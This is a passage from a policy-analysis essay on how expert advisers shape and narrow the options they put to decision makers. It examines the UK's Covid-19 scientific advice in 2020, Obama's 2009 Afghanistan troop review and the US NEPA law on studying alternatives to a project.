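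Ferguson and colleagues mentioned but did not model a stricter option, "a complete lockdown which additionally prevents people going to work". In their scenario of distancing for everyone, contacts at work fell by only a quarter. They also did not model intensive testing and contact tracing, although they noted that South Korea was using this approach and that it would become more feasible once case numbers fell. They modelled only one way of protecting older people, which assumed that 75 percent of over-70s would comply with distancing.

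Imperial College London's Report 9, published in March 2020, stated that it did not consider the ethics or economics of mitigation or suppression, yet it concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

The modellers judged whether a policy was viable mainly by hospital capacity. They ruled out mitigation because they estimated that it would overwhelm hospitals many times over. They didn't invent this test, since the government already aimed to prevent the collapse of the health service. But they judged suppression viable without applying a comparable test to it. They expected it to do enormous social and economic harm, which they hadn't estimated, and they weren't certain it would work in the long term.

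A quarter of a million deaths is a strong reason to reject mitigation, and many people would have rejected it without using the screening rule. But the epidemiology alone couldn't establish that the government should reject it. The government began to introduce voluntary measures on the day the paper appeared and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

### Woolhouse's complaint

Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, took the virus seriously from the start. Counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) had already cited one of his exchanges from January 2020 as among the earliest expert warnings, and when he appeared before the Inquiry, counsel began with emails he had sent and received late that month. But in his book *The Year the World Went Mad* (2022), he argues that lockdowns did great harm and that governments should have tried harder to find alternatives, especially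 ways of protecting the people most at risk.

He told the Inquiry that SAGE and its sub-groups put too much emphasis on consensus. He said that expressing only one view will most likely give policy makers "an overly limited set of options" and so steer them towards one policy, whether or not anyone intends it.

A single scientific view, such as that R is 2.4, can still leave ministers with several responses to choose from. The estimate would determine the policy only under the linear model, in which policy follows from the facts. But Woolhouse has a stronger case when scientists disagree about whether a particular policy would work. If most modellers think that shielding the vulnerable is hopeless and a few think it could succeed, minutes that give only the majority view effectively remove shielding from ministers' options.

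The record from later in 2020 only partly supports him. Advisers told ministers that they could run the pandemic "hot" or "cold", depending on how much infection they would accept in return for fewer restrictions. According to the Government Office for Science, a short national lockdown, or "circuit breaker", was one of SAGE's options that September.

On 9 October, Vallance and Whitty told the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, that two options had a chance of meeting the prime minister's goals: a circuit breaker, or restrictions strong enough to bring R down to 1 or below in the areas where infections were rising quickly. They warned that the government's planned three-tier regional system wouldn't achieve this, even with the minimum measures in the top tier, but ministers introduced it anyway.

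So the advisers did offer an alternative to national lockdown, though severe regional restrictions were probably not the kind Woolhouse wanted. The Government Office for Science also says that SAGE considered different forms of shielding, and objects that some witnesses assumed an approach had been ignored just because the government hadn't adopted it. That objection is fair, but SAGE's minutes don't record minority views, so they are weak evidence of how seriously it considered an idea before rejecting it.

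Edmunds and Woolhouse disagree about lockdown, but both can be right about the advice. Lockdown could easily have kept other options out of the advice once it became government policy, even though modellers had neglected it a few weeks earlier, in early March.

### The case for a single view

Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer for England, defended consensus advice to the Inquiry. He argued that if Vallance and Whitty had presented a range of opinions, the prime minister, who was not a scientist, would inevitably have asked which one to listen to. The prime minister would then have been deciding "on the basis of one person's view" instead of a view that many experts had discussed and tested.

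There is some evidence that ministers would have struggled to judge between scientists. In June 2020, Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, found the difference between relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Vallance didn't think this was unique to Johnson, and a senior civil servant told the Inquiry that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

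But Van-Tam's argument is about a list of scientists' opinions, not a list of policy options. Scientists can agree on what three policies would probably do without agreeing on which is best, so a minister who receives that kind of advice doesn't have to decide which scientist to believe. He might still ask his advisers which policy to choose, but they could refuse to answer, or give an opinion and label it as one. In October 2020 Johnson's government had two options in front of it and picked a third, so ministers could evidently do more than ask their advisers what to do.

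Whitty accepted that leaving out minority views was a "potential weakness", but said ministers had other ways to hear about them. He and Vallance regularly briefed the prime minister and others in person and tried to convey the range of opinion around SAGE's central view. Officials from government departments could also listen to SAGE's debates and report back. Ben Warner, an adviser in the prime minister's office, observed meetings from early February.

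Spoken briefings are valuable because ministers can ask questions and a good adviser can tell when a minister hasn't understood. But Hallett points out that the briefings helped only the people who were there or could get a record of what the advisers had said. Observers could in theory object if the minutes gave a misleading impression of the debate, but she found it unclear whether they generally felt able to.

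Ministers could also seek advice elsewhere. On 20 September 2020, Johnson met scientists who dissented from the official advice, as well as Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. One of the dissenters, Carl Heneghan of Oxford, had joined Cabinet Office discussions as early as April. This weakens the claim that ministers heard only one view, at least by that autumn, but it has no bearing on early March, when the modellers had not yet done the relevant work.

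The other defence is speed. Vallance and Whitty often went straight from SAGE to COBR, and the written minutes followed soon after. The Government Office for Science argues that longer minutes would have taken more time to write, would not necessarily have given ministers better information, and might have gone unread in a crisis. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching consensus took at most two extra days. Hallett considered that delay worthwhile, but thought recording every variant of opinion would have taken significantly longer.

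That is a good reason not to record every view, but a weaker one for leaving out the main alternatives and the most important disagreement, which might take a paragraph to name. Speed also can't explain why lockdown got so little attention in early March, since the modellers were working on other measures at the time.

Hallett concluded that, on balance, consensus worked well. She thought it had strengthened and broadened the advice and spared ministers from judging between competing experts. In her first report, published in July 2024, she had been more critical of the years before the pandemic, finding that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options and had not sufficiently challenged the advice. She recommended that governments use "red teams" to challenge plans and the advice behind them.

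The two findings don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and somewhat different groups of advisers. But planners who see few options before a pandemic will probably have few worked out when it starts, and in March 2020 ministers were relying on plans and modelling groups from that earlier period.

### Advocacy, accident or failure to ask?

SAGE claimed to be neutral, so it meets the first condition for stealth issue advocacy. The evidence is mixed on the second condition, which is that the list of options was narrowed to favour one policy. But the narrowing in early March looks much more like an accident than advocacy.

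That narrowing favoured milder measures, but there is little evidence that the modellers neglected lockdown because they disliked it. Some did have doubts. On 10 March, Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, wrote to Warner that the cure, such as "massive social distancing, shutdowns", could be worse than the disease. But six days later he and his colleagues published the case for suppression, which makes a hidden campaign against it unlikely. Edmunds also volunteered an explanation that reflects badly on his own work. People can misremember their motives, but nothing in his account suggests that he was trying to steer ministers away from lockdown.

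Report 9 comes closer to advocacy because its conclusion recommends a strategy, but it does little of this by stealth. Ferguson and colleagues published their assumptions, named some of the options they hadn't modelled and admitted that they had left out ethics and economics. A careful reader could see where the science ended, though most readers were likely to remember the phrase "only viable strategy".

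Woolhouse's complaint is also about the effect of leaving out minority views, not the scientists' motives. The omission can narrow a minister's choices even when every scientist involved is trying to be fair.

Ministers made the narrowing worse by not saying what they wanted. Hallett found that the advisory groups lacked clearly stated policy objectives and "red lines", and that this made modellers conservative about which measures they studied. Robert Hoyle, a scientist in the Welsh Government, faced the same problem. He asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was, and never got an answer much clearer than that it was to reduce harm.

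Sometimes ministers didn't ask for advice. In July 2020 the government announced Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that subsidised restaurant meals, without consulting SAGE or Vallance on its likely effect on infections. It also designed the tier system without first asking SAGE for advice. In Northern Ireland, Arlene Foster, then first minister, complained to the Inquiry that ministers had too little access to the scientific papers behind the advice, but Hallett found no evidence that politicians there had asked to see them.

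British ministers also did not need SAGE to tell them about lockdown, because China had already imposed one. They could have commissioned a study of lockdown at any time in February, whereas Oregon's voters could not put a smaller school budget on the ballot.

The scientists could also have asked the government observers at their meetings, whose job included explaining what policy makers needed. But only ministers could say what they would accept, so they bear more of the responsibility for leaving modellers to guess.

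The government's later remedy was to have Rob Harrison, who ran the Covid-19 taskforce, attend SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings from December 2020. Edmunds says this gave the modellers a better understanding of "what could be conceivable policy". It presumably saved them from wasting time on measures that nobody would adopt. But modellers who know what ministers find inconceivable may never produce the estimates that would change ministers' minds.

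### A menu of options

Hallett wants to keep consensus, but she wrote that in future emergencies the minutes should also state how confident the group is and explain the main uncertainties. She added that it would be useful for the advisory body to provide "a menu of options", along with advice on them. She insisted that this would not turn the advisers into policy makers, because ministers would still make the decision.

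A menu would address Woolhouse's concern about options without requiring scientists to give ministers a set of conflicting opinions. It would also move SAGE from science arbiter towards honest broker of policy alternatives. Somebody would still have to decide which options to include, and in early March 2020 the people who thought lockdown politically unlikely could have left it out for that reason.

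The government never directly answered the request. Hallett had put it in the body of her report, outside the 19 formal recommendations, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), published in March, covers only those 19. Other findings went to "policy teams for consideration". In its introduction, the Cabinet Office agrees that decision makers in an emergency need "a range of options to consider", but it doesn't ask SAGE to provide one.

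The pandemic strategy for England that the UK government (2026) published the same month comes closest to a menu. By 2030, the health department is to work with other departments on a catalogue of possible measures, from better ventilation and partial home-working to stay-at-home advice. The catalogue is to include some measures that Britain didn't use against Covid-19, and to set out the possible health benefits, costs and social effects of each measure. Keir Starmer's Labour government, which made the commitment, has since left office, according to a notice on an implementation report for the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

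In some ways this is better than what Hallett requested, because departments can assess economic costs, which SAGE does not do. Officials would also write the catalogue before an emergency, when they have time to study measures that seem unlikely. A modeller who found stay-at-home orders in an official catalogue would have less reason to assume that ministers had ruled them out.

But the catalogue would be the government's own list, drawn up by departments that answer to ministers, whereas Hallett wanted the scientific advisers to provide one during the emergency. The UK government concedes that the catalogue "can never prove exhaustive", because nobody knows what the next pandemic will be like. The commitment doesn't include a record of the measures officials considered and left out. A minister would need that record to spot another guess like the one in March 2020.

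## The 2009 review of troop numbers in Afghanistan

In autumn 2009, President Barack Obama repeatedly told his military advisers that he wanted more options for the war in Afghanistan, so they had less to guess about than the British modellers who, in March 2020, had to guess what ministers would accept. In November 2009, after two months of meetings, Obama complained that the advisers had essentially given him one option.

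In *Obama's Wars* (2010), the journalist Bob Woodward reconstructs the review from participants' notes and from interviews, including one with Obama. He gives a lot of space to White House officials who thought the Pentagon was manipulating the president, so his account is better evidence of what people proposed than of why.

### McChrystal's three figures

General Stanley McChrystal, the new US commander in Afghanistan, wrote a secret assessment that summer, warning that without more forces in the next 12 months the war would probably end in failure. Woodward obtained a copy, and the *Washington Post* published his story about it on 21 September. The United States already had 68,000 troops in the country, roughly twice as many as when Obama took office. By the end of the month, television commentators were debating a request for 40,000 more, which Obama's advisers had not yet discussed with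 him.

Obama was the first to narrow the options. On 30 September he asked a meeting of about 18 people whether anyone thought the United States should leave Afghanistan. Nobody spoke, and he moved on. After that, nobody had much reason to work on the option of withdrawal, though no adviser had hidden it from him.

McChrystal presented three options to senior officials on 8 October and to Obama the next day. The smallest was 10,000 to 11,000 troops, mainly to train Afghan forces. The middle one was 40,000 for counterinsurgency, which meant protecting the population in selected areas. The largest was 85,000, also for counterinsurgency, and even that would protect only about 60 percent of Afghans.

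Press reports from the time give different figures. ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* lists sending no more troops as the lowest option and "far more than 40,000" as the highest. Common Dreams (2009) gave 80,000 as the "low risk" option and 20,000 as the "high risk" one. Woodward describes the actual slides, so his figures are probably the most reliable. The disagreement over the lowest option still matters, because a president who wants a small commitment would see 10,000 trainers and no reinforcements as quite different choices.

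Woodward infers that the 85,000-troop option was "apparently" there to make 40,000 look more appealing, which would make it a decoy. McChrystal later gave Obama a better reason for mentioning it when he said that 40,000 troops would not fully resource a counterinsurgency and 85,000 would come closer. A president should know how many troops the full version of a strategy needs. But the option was still on the list in November, when everyone agreed that the army didn't have the troops for it.

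Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had complained about this habit thirty years earlier. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), he joked that officials would offer a policy maker nuclear war, present policy or surrender. Time's *Crisis and Confrontation* reprints his remark that a totally ignorant decision maker could satisfy his departments by always choosing Option Two, and the Pentagon's slides listed the 40,000-troop option as Force Option 2.

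Kissinger had a personal interest in this, though. Under a plan Nixon approved before his inauguration, Kissinger would define the alternatives and control the process, according to The New York Review of Books. The plan gave him the power to list the options, which he had accused the departments of abusing.

McChrystal offered no option between 11,000 and 40,000 troops. As the arithmetic of middle options suggests, that gap mattered more than his inclusion of an 85,000-troop option.

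### The option that Mullen held back

Vice President Joe Biden proposed an option in that gap, "counterterrorism plus", which would send more forces, some to hunt the Taliban and others to train the Afghan army and police, without trying to protect most of the population. When White House staff asked the Pentagon to evaluate it, McChrystal sent a two-page paper saying that it wouldn't work. He argued that counterterrorism forces need intelligence about whom to attack, and that this comes from conventional troops living among villagers. Biden replied that 68,000 troops were already there to collect it.

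Biden had no staff who could turn his idea into a military plan, so he asked General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to write one. Cartwright designed a "hybrid" plan for 20,000 troops, half for raids on the Taliban and half for training. His superior, Admiral Mike Mullen, refused to send it to the White House. Cartwright told Mullen that he was "not in the business of withholding options".

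The law supported Cartwright, since a member of the Joint Chiefs may give the president independent advice, and the chairman has to submit it alongside his own. James Jones, the national security adviser, still worried about going around the chairman. Obama settled the matter by ordering Mullen and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, to present the hybrid.

On 14 October, Mullen held a four-hour war game to test the different troop levels, though it was closer to a seminar in which he put questions to the participants. General David Petraeus, McChrystal's superior, said during the session that he knew of no way to war-game a counterinsurgency. Cartwright came away thinking that the hybrid was still viable. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, called the exercise a good warm-up and asked when the next one was, but no other was held. Four weeks later, Petraeus told Obama that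 the game had shown 20,000 troops wouldn't work. Neither Cartwright nor Blair was in the room to disagree. Obama said that if they had war-gamed it, he would accept that, though he later told Woodward that his decisions hadn't depended on any war game.

Karl Eikenberry, the US ambassador in Kabul and a retired general, raised another challenge in a diplomatic cable on 6 November. He warned that more troops would make the Afghan government more dependent on the United States, and asked for a study of "all our strategic options" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2010). White House officials had asked him to put his doubts in writing, but he hadn't told the commanders about the cable beforehand, and Mullen called it a betrayal. Petraeus thought that Eikenberry's concerns were reasonable but had already been answered, and that his request for a study came far too late.

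### From four options to 30,000

On 26 October, Obama told Gates and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, that so far he had a choice between 40,000 troops and nothing. His budget director had just estimated that McChrystal's strategy would cost $889 billion over ten years. Four days later, Obama asked the Joint Chiefs for "three real options". That same day, Gates sent him a compromise proposal for 30,000 to 35,000 troops.

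Mullen presented the resulting list on 11 November.

| Extra US troops | Stated purpose | What the advisers told Obama |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | Counterinsurgency with something closer to full resources | The forces were not available |
| 40,000 | Protect the population | The best option, according to Mullen |
| 30,000–35,000 | A surge of about two years, with a decision on a further brigade in December 2010 | The 40,000 without its final brigade, as McChrystal confirmed |
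| 20,000 | Disrupt the Taliban and train Afghan forces | Not enough to accomplish the mission |

*Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options*, published in the Los Angeles Times that morning, also reported four options, but put the smallest at fewer than 10,000 troops and the largest at 40,000. According to Woodward, McChrystal's small training option was no longer on the slides.

Obama said that two of the four options were unrealistic and the other two were practically the same. Mullen answered that the military had tried to present a range of options, though it believed McChrystal's was best. Gates conceded that they owed the president another option. Woodward writes that they never provided one, and Obama acknowledged to him that he had helped design the final plan.

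On 23 November, Obama asked what the commanders would do if Congress refused to pay for the 40,000 troops. McChrystal said he hadn't developed the idea in detail, but he would pull back to the main population centres, train Afghan forces and keep attacking the Taliban's sanctuaries. Cartwright pointed out that this was essentially the hybrid. Three of Obama's aides thought it sounded plausible, though Petraeus called it a recipe for a slow loss. By asking about the fallback, Obama had got the field commander to describe a smaller plan, which nobody had managed by asking for options.

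Two days later, Obama told Gates that he would send 30,000. Gates asked for another 4,500 support troops and a 10 percent margin. Obama calculated that this would bring the total to 37,500 and refused. He said that if Gates couldn't support 30,000, he would send 10,000 trainers and "hope for the best". Gates agreed to the 30,000. This time the president made the take-it-or-leave-it offer with an unattractive fallback, much as the Oregon school boards had done.

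Obama then dictated six pages of orders, which allowed Gates up to 3,000 more troops in exceptional circumstances and ruled out a fully resourced counterinsurgency. In a speech on 1 December, quoted in *Obama and Afghanistan*, he announced the 30,000-troop increase and said that troops would begin to come home after 18 months.

It's hard to say how much the list of options influenced Obama. In October he had asked why 15,000 to 20,000 troops wouldn't be enough, yet he ended up ordering 30,000. But he knew about the smaller options and could have ordered one. Cartwright concluded that he chose 30,000 to keep his team together.

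### The officers' case

The officers could say that Obama had set the strategy and they had only worked out what it required. The policy he adopted in March was vague enough to support that claim. Obama told Woodward that it "retained ambiguity about what our central mission was", and some officials had taken it as a commitment to full counterinsurgency. Gates's plan for carrying out the policy, written that summer, set the goal of defeating the insurgency.

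This defends the first request well, but what followed less well. By October, Gates, Petraeus and McChrystal all accepted that they could not defeat the Taliban outright. Clinton asked McChrystal whether a more modest goal would need fewer troops, and he said no. The next day McChrystal told Obama that a different mission would change the request, then showed him the same three figures. General George Casey, the head of the army, told Obama on 30 October that the change of goal made a big difference to the number of troops needed. Gates offered a lower number that day, but according to Woodward he reached it largely by reasoning that some troops couldn't arrive for a year and that allies could supply others.

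Officers also shouldn't make a plan they expect to fail look better than it is. Petraeus had a serious objection to the hybrid. He thought ordinary infantry brigades, sent to disrupt the Taliban without enough helicopters and intelligence, would antagonize villagers and achieve little. The commentator at Outside the Beltway found the commanders' position legitimate because they saw no honourable alternative. But an adviser can list an option and say it will probably fail, as Mullen eventually did with the hybrid. And if the officers held the 20,000-troop hybrid to such a high standard, they should not have listed an option that required 85,000 troops they couldn't send.

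Finally, President Obama could demand more options, and he did. Sapolsky (2010), in *Obama's War*, argues that he could have forced officials to provide them, since he appoints the key ones. Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the same point to Obama, reminding him that there were other generals. Small Wars Journal blames Jones, Gates, Mullen and Obama himself for the "tight filters" on Obama's alternatives.

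Replacing generals in the middle of a war is risky. An aide warned Obama that sending only trainers might lead Gates to resign, and a colonel on Obama's staff told him he would probably have to replace McChrystal if he overruled him. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told colleagues that no Democratic president could go against military advice, especially if he had asked for it. This pressure came from the commanders' unanimity and the public debate over the leaked assessment, and a complete list of options wouldn't have removed it.

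### "Best military advice"

In early October, Petraeus told Senator Lindsey Graham that he would give the president his "best professional military advice, period". According to Woodward, Petraeus said in the same conversation that the war needed 40,000 more troops but that his minimum would probably be 30,000. On 23 November he told Obama that they couldn't do it with fewer than 40,000. Either he had changed his mind in between or he was bargaining.

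The phrase "best military advice" has since become common among American officers. James Golby, then a US army major, and Mara Karlin, a former senior Pentagon official, argue in *Why "Best Military Advice" is Bad for the Military—and Worse for Civilians* (2018) that it harms both the military and civilians, and that younger officers will come to see it as the ideal. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, they found that the term is poorly defined and has no basis in statute, military doctrine or professional norms.

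Sholtis (2019) describes the idea as an attempt to separate the military's own recommendations from the political decisions made above it. An officer who says only what the military problem requires, and leaves the politics to politicians, seems to respect civilian control. But Sholtis thinks that in practice the idea makes officers sceptical of making decisions collaboratively or openly.

The separation is also difficult to maintain because the number of troops depends on the goal, and the goal is political. Obama kept revising the goal as he learned what each version would require. A single finished recommendation from the Pentagon doesn't help much with such revisions. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) similarly argues that military advice has to change as political conditions do. *Purely Military Advice*, a US Army monograph that uses the 2009 surge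 as a case study, concludes that officers planning operations need to understand the political aims of the war.

A single professional recommendation can be honest expertise, but it becomes pressure when the adviser treats it as the only military answer and keeps colleagues' answers from the decision maker. The law that protected Cartwright is based on the assumption that senior officers will sometimes disagree, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there is one "best" piece of advice.

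The commanders argued openly for 40,000 more troops, so on that point they were issue advocates but not stealthy ones. They came much closer to stealth issue advocacy when they claimed to be neutral about other things. Mullen described a list with one favoured option as a range, and Petraeus presented a discussion among officials as a test that the hybrid option had failed.

### Rival advisers

Since advisers will have preferences anyway, a president can try to have them debate each other. Alexander George (1972), a political scientist at Stanford, proposed a system for this in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*. Advocates from different parts of the government argue for their options in front of the president, who then decides.

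George didn't expect this to happen by itself. In ordinary bureaucratic politics, the strongest department wins, so he gave the executive three jobs. The first is to make sure every interesting option has an advocate. The second is to make up for differences in advocates' resources, such as staff and information. The third is to watch for nine malfunctions. One occurs when advisers settle their differences privately and bring the president a unanimous recommendation, and another when only an option's supporters have tested its assumptions.

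Obama's review looked a lot like multiple advocacy. Over nine sessions he heard Biden and Eikenberry argue against Petraeus and McChrystal, and he questioned them all. The review failed as multiple advocacy mainly because the two sides had unequal resources. Only the Pentagon could turn an idea into a credible troop plan, so Biden's option depended on an organisation whose leaders opposed it. Mullen, who had tried to block the option, ran the war game that was their most prominent test of it.

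The review also lacked an effective manager. Blair thought that Jones had no control over the process, since several other White House officials had direct access to the president. Jones wrote his own compromise proposal for 20,000 US troops, supplemented by Afghan and NATO brigades, but left it on his computer. A stronger manager might have had the hybrid option studied properly. But that person would also control which options were considered, as Kissinger had under Nixon. They would need enough influence to overrule a defence secretary, and would have to avoid favouring an option of their own.

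Open rivalry among advisers also has drawbacks. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which reviews three decades of later research, warns presidents about destructive conflict among advisers as well as excessive conformity. Obama's review lasted more than two months and details leaked repeatedly, while former vice president Dick Cheney accused him of dithering. Some Pentagon civilians said Mullen and Cartwright were barely on speaking terms by the end.

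An alternative to a genuine advocate is a devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue for a view they may not hold. The same review finds that this helps somewhat against conformity but is difficult to do well. In 2009, withdrawal was the option that most needed a devil's advocate, because nobody spoke up for it when Obama asked whether anyone in the room supported it.

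## Legal duties to list alternatives: US environmental review and British medical consent

Obama had trouble getting more options from his generals even when he asked for them. In some fields, the law requires experts to present alternatives without being asked. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the alternatives to any major project that would significantly affect the environment. Since 2015, British doctors have had to tell patients about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend.

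Both laws limit the duty to "reasonable" alternatives, because no one could list every possible alternative. Courts have therefore had to settle who decides what is reasonable.

### How environmental review works

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency planning a major action to publish an environmental impact statement, a study of the likely effects and of the alternatives. The duty also covers city and company projects that need a federal permit. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then decides. NEPA doesn't require a particular choice, so the agency may pick a damaging option as long as it has studied the others properly.

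Every list includes "no action", which describes what happens if the agency refuses the proposal. In 1978, the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations requiring agencies to study all reasonable alternatives in depth and to explain briefly why they had dropped any others. None of the British or military advisers described above had to give a written reason for leaving an option out.

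The statement also includes a passage on "purpose and need", which explains why the agency is considering the project. The agency can use this passage to screen out alternatives: if one wouldn't serve the purpose, it isn't reasonable, and the agency doesn't have to study it in depth.

Clarence Thomas, then a federal appeals judge, explained this in *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991) with a hypothetical nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. If the purpose of licensing the reactor is to supply New England with electricity, a reactor at Lake Placid, New York, might do just as well. If the purpose is also to create jobs in Vernon, Lake Placid is left off the list without anyone having to find a fault with it.

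An agency that already knows which project it wants can therefore write the purpose to fit that project. Kirsch and Rippy (1991), in *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington*, suggested separating the need from the purpose. The need would be an objective description of what is lacking, such as enough electricity for a region, and it alone would determine the range of alternatives. The purpose could reflect the agency's own mission and would explain why the agency preferred one alternative.

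This would help, but someone still has to describe the need. Kirsch and Rippy say that in their electricity example the agency must examine other ways of increasing the region's capacity. That description already leaves out persuading people to use less electricity.

### A reservoir for Marion, Illinois

In 1989 the city of Marion asked the US Army Corps of Engineers for a permit to dam Sugar Creek, one of the last free-flowing streams in southern Illinois. The new lake would supply 8.9 million gallons of water a day. Marion was getting 1.1 million from its old lake and 600,000 from elsewhere. It planned to sell some of the new water to the neighbouring Lake of Egypt Water District, which also wanted more water for its 15,000 rural customers.

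The Corps first concluded that the dam would have no significant effect on the environment, although it expected two species to disappear from the creek. Landowners and the Sierra Club sued. The trial judge cancelled the permit and told the Corps to write a full impact statement, remarking that it had never asked why Marion had to supply the water district too. The Corps finished the statement in 1995, still considering only single sources that could supply both Marion and the water district, and reissued the permit a year later.

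Judge Cudahy (1997), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, rejected the statement. He saw no reason why two customers with the same problem needed the same solution. The landowners had suggested connecting Marion's treatment plant to an existing pipeline from Rend Lake. The pipeline was seven miles from the plant, while Sugar Creek was twelve. The water district could then have found its own supply. The Corps had not studied this or any other combination of two sources.

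The Corps argued that it had to accept the purpose its applicant had chosen. Cudahy answered that the relevant purpose was the general goal of supplying both customers with water, and that a single reservoir was only one way to do that. He wrote that an obvious way to get around NEPA is to "contrive a purpose so slender" that competing alternatives no longer count as reasonable. Marion claimed that two projects would cost more than one, but the record contained no figures to support this.

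He objected that neither the Corps nor the public could know whether a single source was best until someone checked. He thought it might well be, and he did not say that the dam was a bad idea. He presumed that the failure to check was inadvertent, but still found the list of alternatives too narrow.

By then Marion had waited eight years and still had no new water supply. Cudahy regretted this, but blamed the officials who had refused to look at the alternatives. The blame is fair to the Corps, but the outcome is less fair to Marion's residents, who had to wait because of a mistake in someone else's report.

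### An airport for Toledo, Ohio

The appeals court in Washington had taken a more lenient view six years earlier, in the case in which Thomas gave his reactor example. Burlington Air Express flew cargo out of an old hangar in Fort Wayne, Indiana. After looking at seventeen sites in four states, it chose to move to Toledo, where the port authority wanted to expand the airport and expected a thousand new jobs. The expansion needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People who lived near the Toledo airport sued, arguing that the FAA should have studied keeping the operation in Fort Wayne.

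The FAA had described five courses of action but analysed only two in depth: approving the plan and doing nothing. Thomas, writing for the majority, accepted this. Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but wanted the market to decide where they went. The FAA could therefore reasonably aim to help launch a hub in Toledo and support the city's economy, and no airport outside the Toledo area would serve those aims.

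Thomas did set a limit. An agency may not define its aims so unreasonably narrowly that only one alternative would achieve them, because the statement would then become "a foreordained formality". But he also described the Toledo plan as the only proposal that might reasonably accomplish the FAA's goal. He presumably thought the goal was narrow, but not unreasonably so given what Congress had said, in which case the limit won't stop many agencies.

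His objection to the Chicago court's approach is better. That court had used the "general goal" test in an earlier case, and Thomas asked who decides how general the goal should be. The goal of Burlington's move could be described as a hub for Toledo, a hub for Burlington or a way of delivering freight in the Midwest. Each description produces a different list of alternatives, so judges who choose the description are partly choosing the project.

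Cudahy's later opinion doesn't really answer this. He picked a level of generality that seemed obvious, and it probably was obvious for a city that wants water. Marion could also have built the pipeline to Rend Lake itself, whereas Toledo's port authority could hardly expand an airport in Indiana. So the Illinois case was easier, and a judge could think both courts got the right result.

How the two agencies stated their purposes is harder to defend. Kirsch and Rippy point out that the FAA had never given reviving Toledo's economy as its goal, and had discussed growth only as a benefit of the project. Thomas inferred the goal, and the trial court in the Marion case also had to infer the single-source purpose. Neither agency had clearly written down the rule that eliminated the main alternatives, although the process is meant to put reasons in writing.

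### How Fort Wayne dropped out

James Buckley, who dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling on this point, examined how Fort Wayne had been ruled out. Burlington's consultants had compared the sites in a confidential report. The FAA neither summarised the report nor said whether it had seen it. The consultants told the agency that their overall business judgment favoured Toledo, which does not establish that every other site was unworkable.

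Burlington admitted that it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne, which had failed to offer a competitive funding package. In April 1990, Fort Wayne's airport authority wrote that it could put together a package similar to Toledo's. Burlington replied warmly and said it would look to Fort Wayne if the Toledo plan ran into trouble. In June, its chief executive told the FAA that the company had no viable alternative to Toledo, and the FAA accepted this without further inquiry.

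Buckley thought an agency should be sceptical of what a project's main beneficiary tells it, though he didn't accuse Burlington of lying. Otherwise, he wrote, an applicant can sort through the alternatives privately and present the government with a take-it-or-leave-it proposition. That would give applicants the kind of power the Oregon school boards had.

He also found that the FAA had misdescribed the fallback. The agency counted the jobs and income Toledo would go without if the FAA refused, but not those Fort Wayne would keep. Burlington's payroll was $8 million in Fort Wayne and would start at $9 million in Toledo, so most of Toledo's gain would be Fort Wayne's loss. Oregon voters made a similar error when they overlooked state aid.

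The FAA's best defence was that it had no power to send Burlington to Fort Wayne, so there was little point in studying that option. But even an official who can only approve or reject a proposal needs to know about the alternatives. The FAA could refuse to approve Toledo, and whether it should refuse depended on what Burlington would do next. If the company would return to Fort Wayne and do less environmental damage there, refusing would look much better.

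Fort Wayne might have lost anyway in a proper comparison. In another part of his opinion, Thomas mentioned its outdated airport, its distance from Burlington's main markets and its limited pool of workers.

The Washington court later accepted another strict screening rule. Federal highway officials planning a new bridge near Alexandria, Virginia, dropped every ten-lane design because none could carry the up to 300,000 vehicles a day they expected in 2020. Their own analysis showed that ten lanes could carry up to 295,000. The trial judge thought a 2 percent shortfall was no reason to skip a serious study of a ten-lane bridge. The appeals court reversed the decision, according to *Alexandria Hist. Restoration and Preservation Comm'n v. Federal Highway Admin*, a US Department of Justice brief defending the highway officials. The trial judge seems to have had the better argument, because a traffic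 forecast made so far ahead could easily be wrong by more than 2 percent.

### Changes since 2023

In 2023, Congress rewrote the duty and put into the statute the screening rule that courts and regulators had developed. Alternatives must now be technically and economically feasible, as Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025) mentions, and must meet the proposal's purpose and need. Agencies have to consider only "a reasonable range" of alternatives, and most impact statements can be no longer than 150 pages.

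The amendments also let a project's sponsor draft the impact statement under the agency's supervision. In the Toledo case, the port authority had picked the consultant who wrote most of the statement, and even Thomas held that this broke the rules of the time. The agency must still evaluate a sponsor's draft independently and take responsibility for it, but the sponsor gets the first chance to describe the project's purpose.

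Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) notes that the White House council withdrew its NEPA regulations in early 2025. The withdrawal ended the government-wide rule that agencies explain why they dropped an alternative. Agencies now rely on their own procedures. They can still give reasons for each omission, and a court may still fault them for an unexplained decision.

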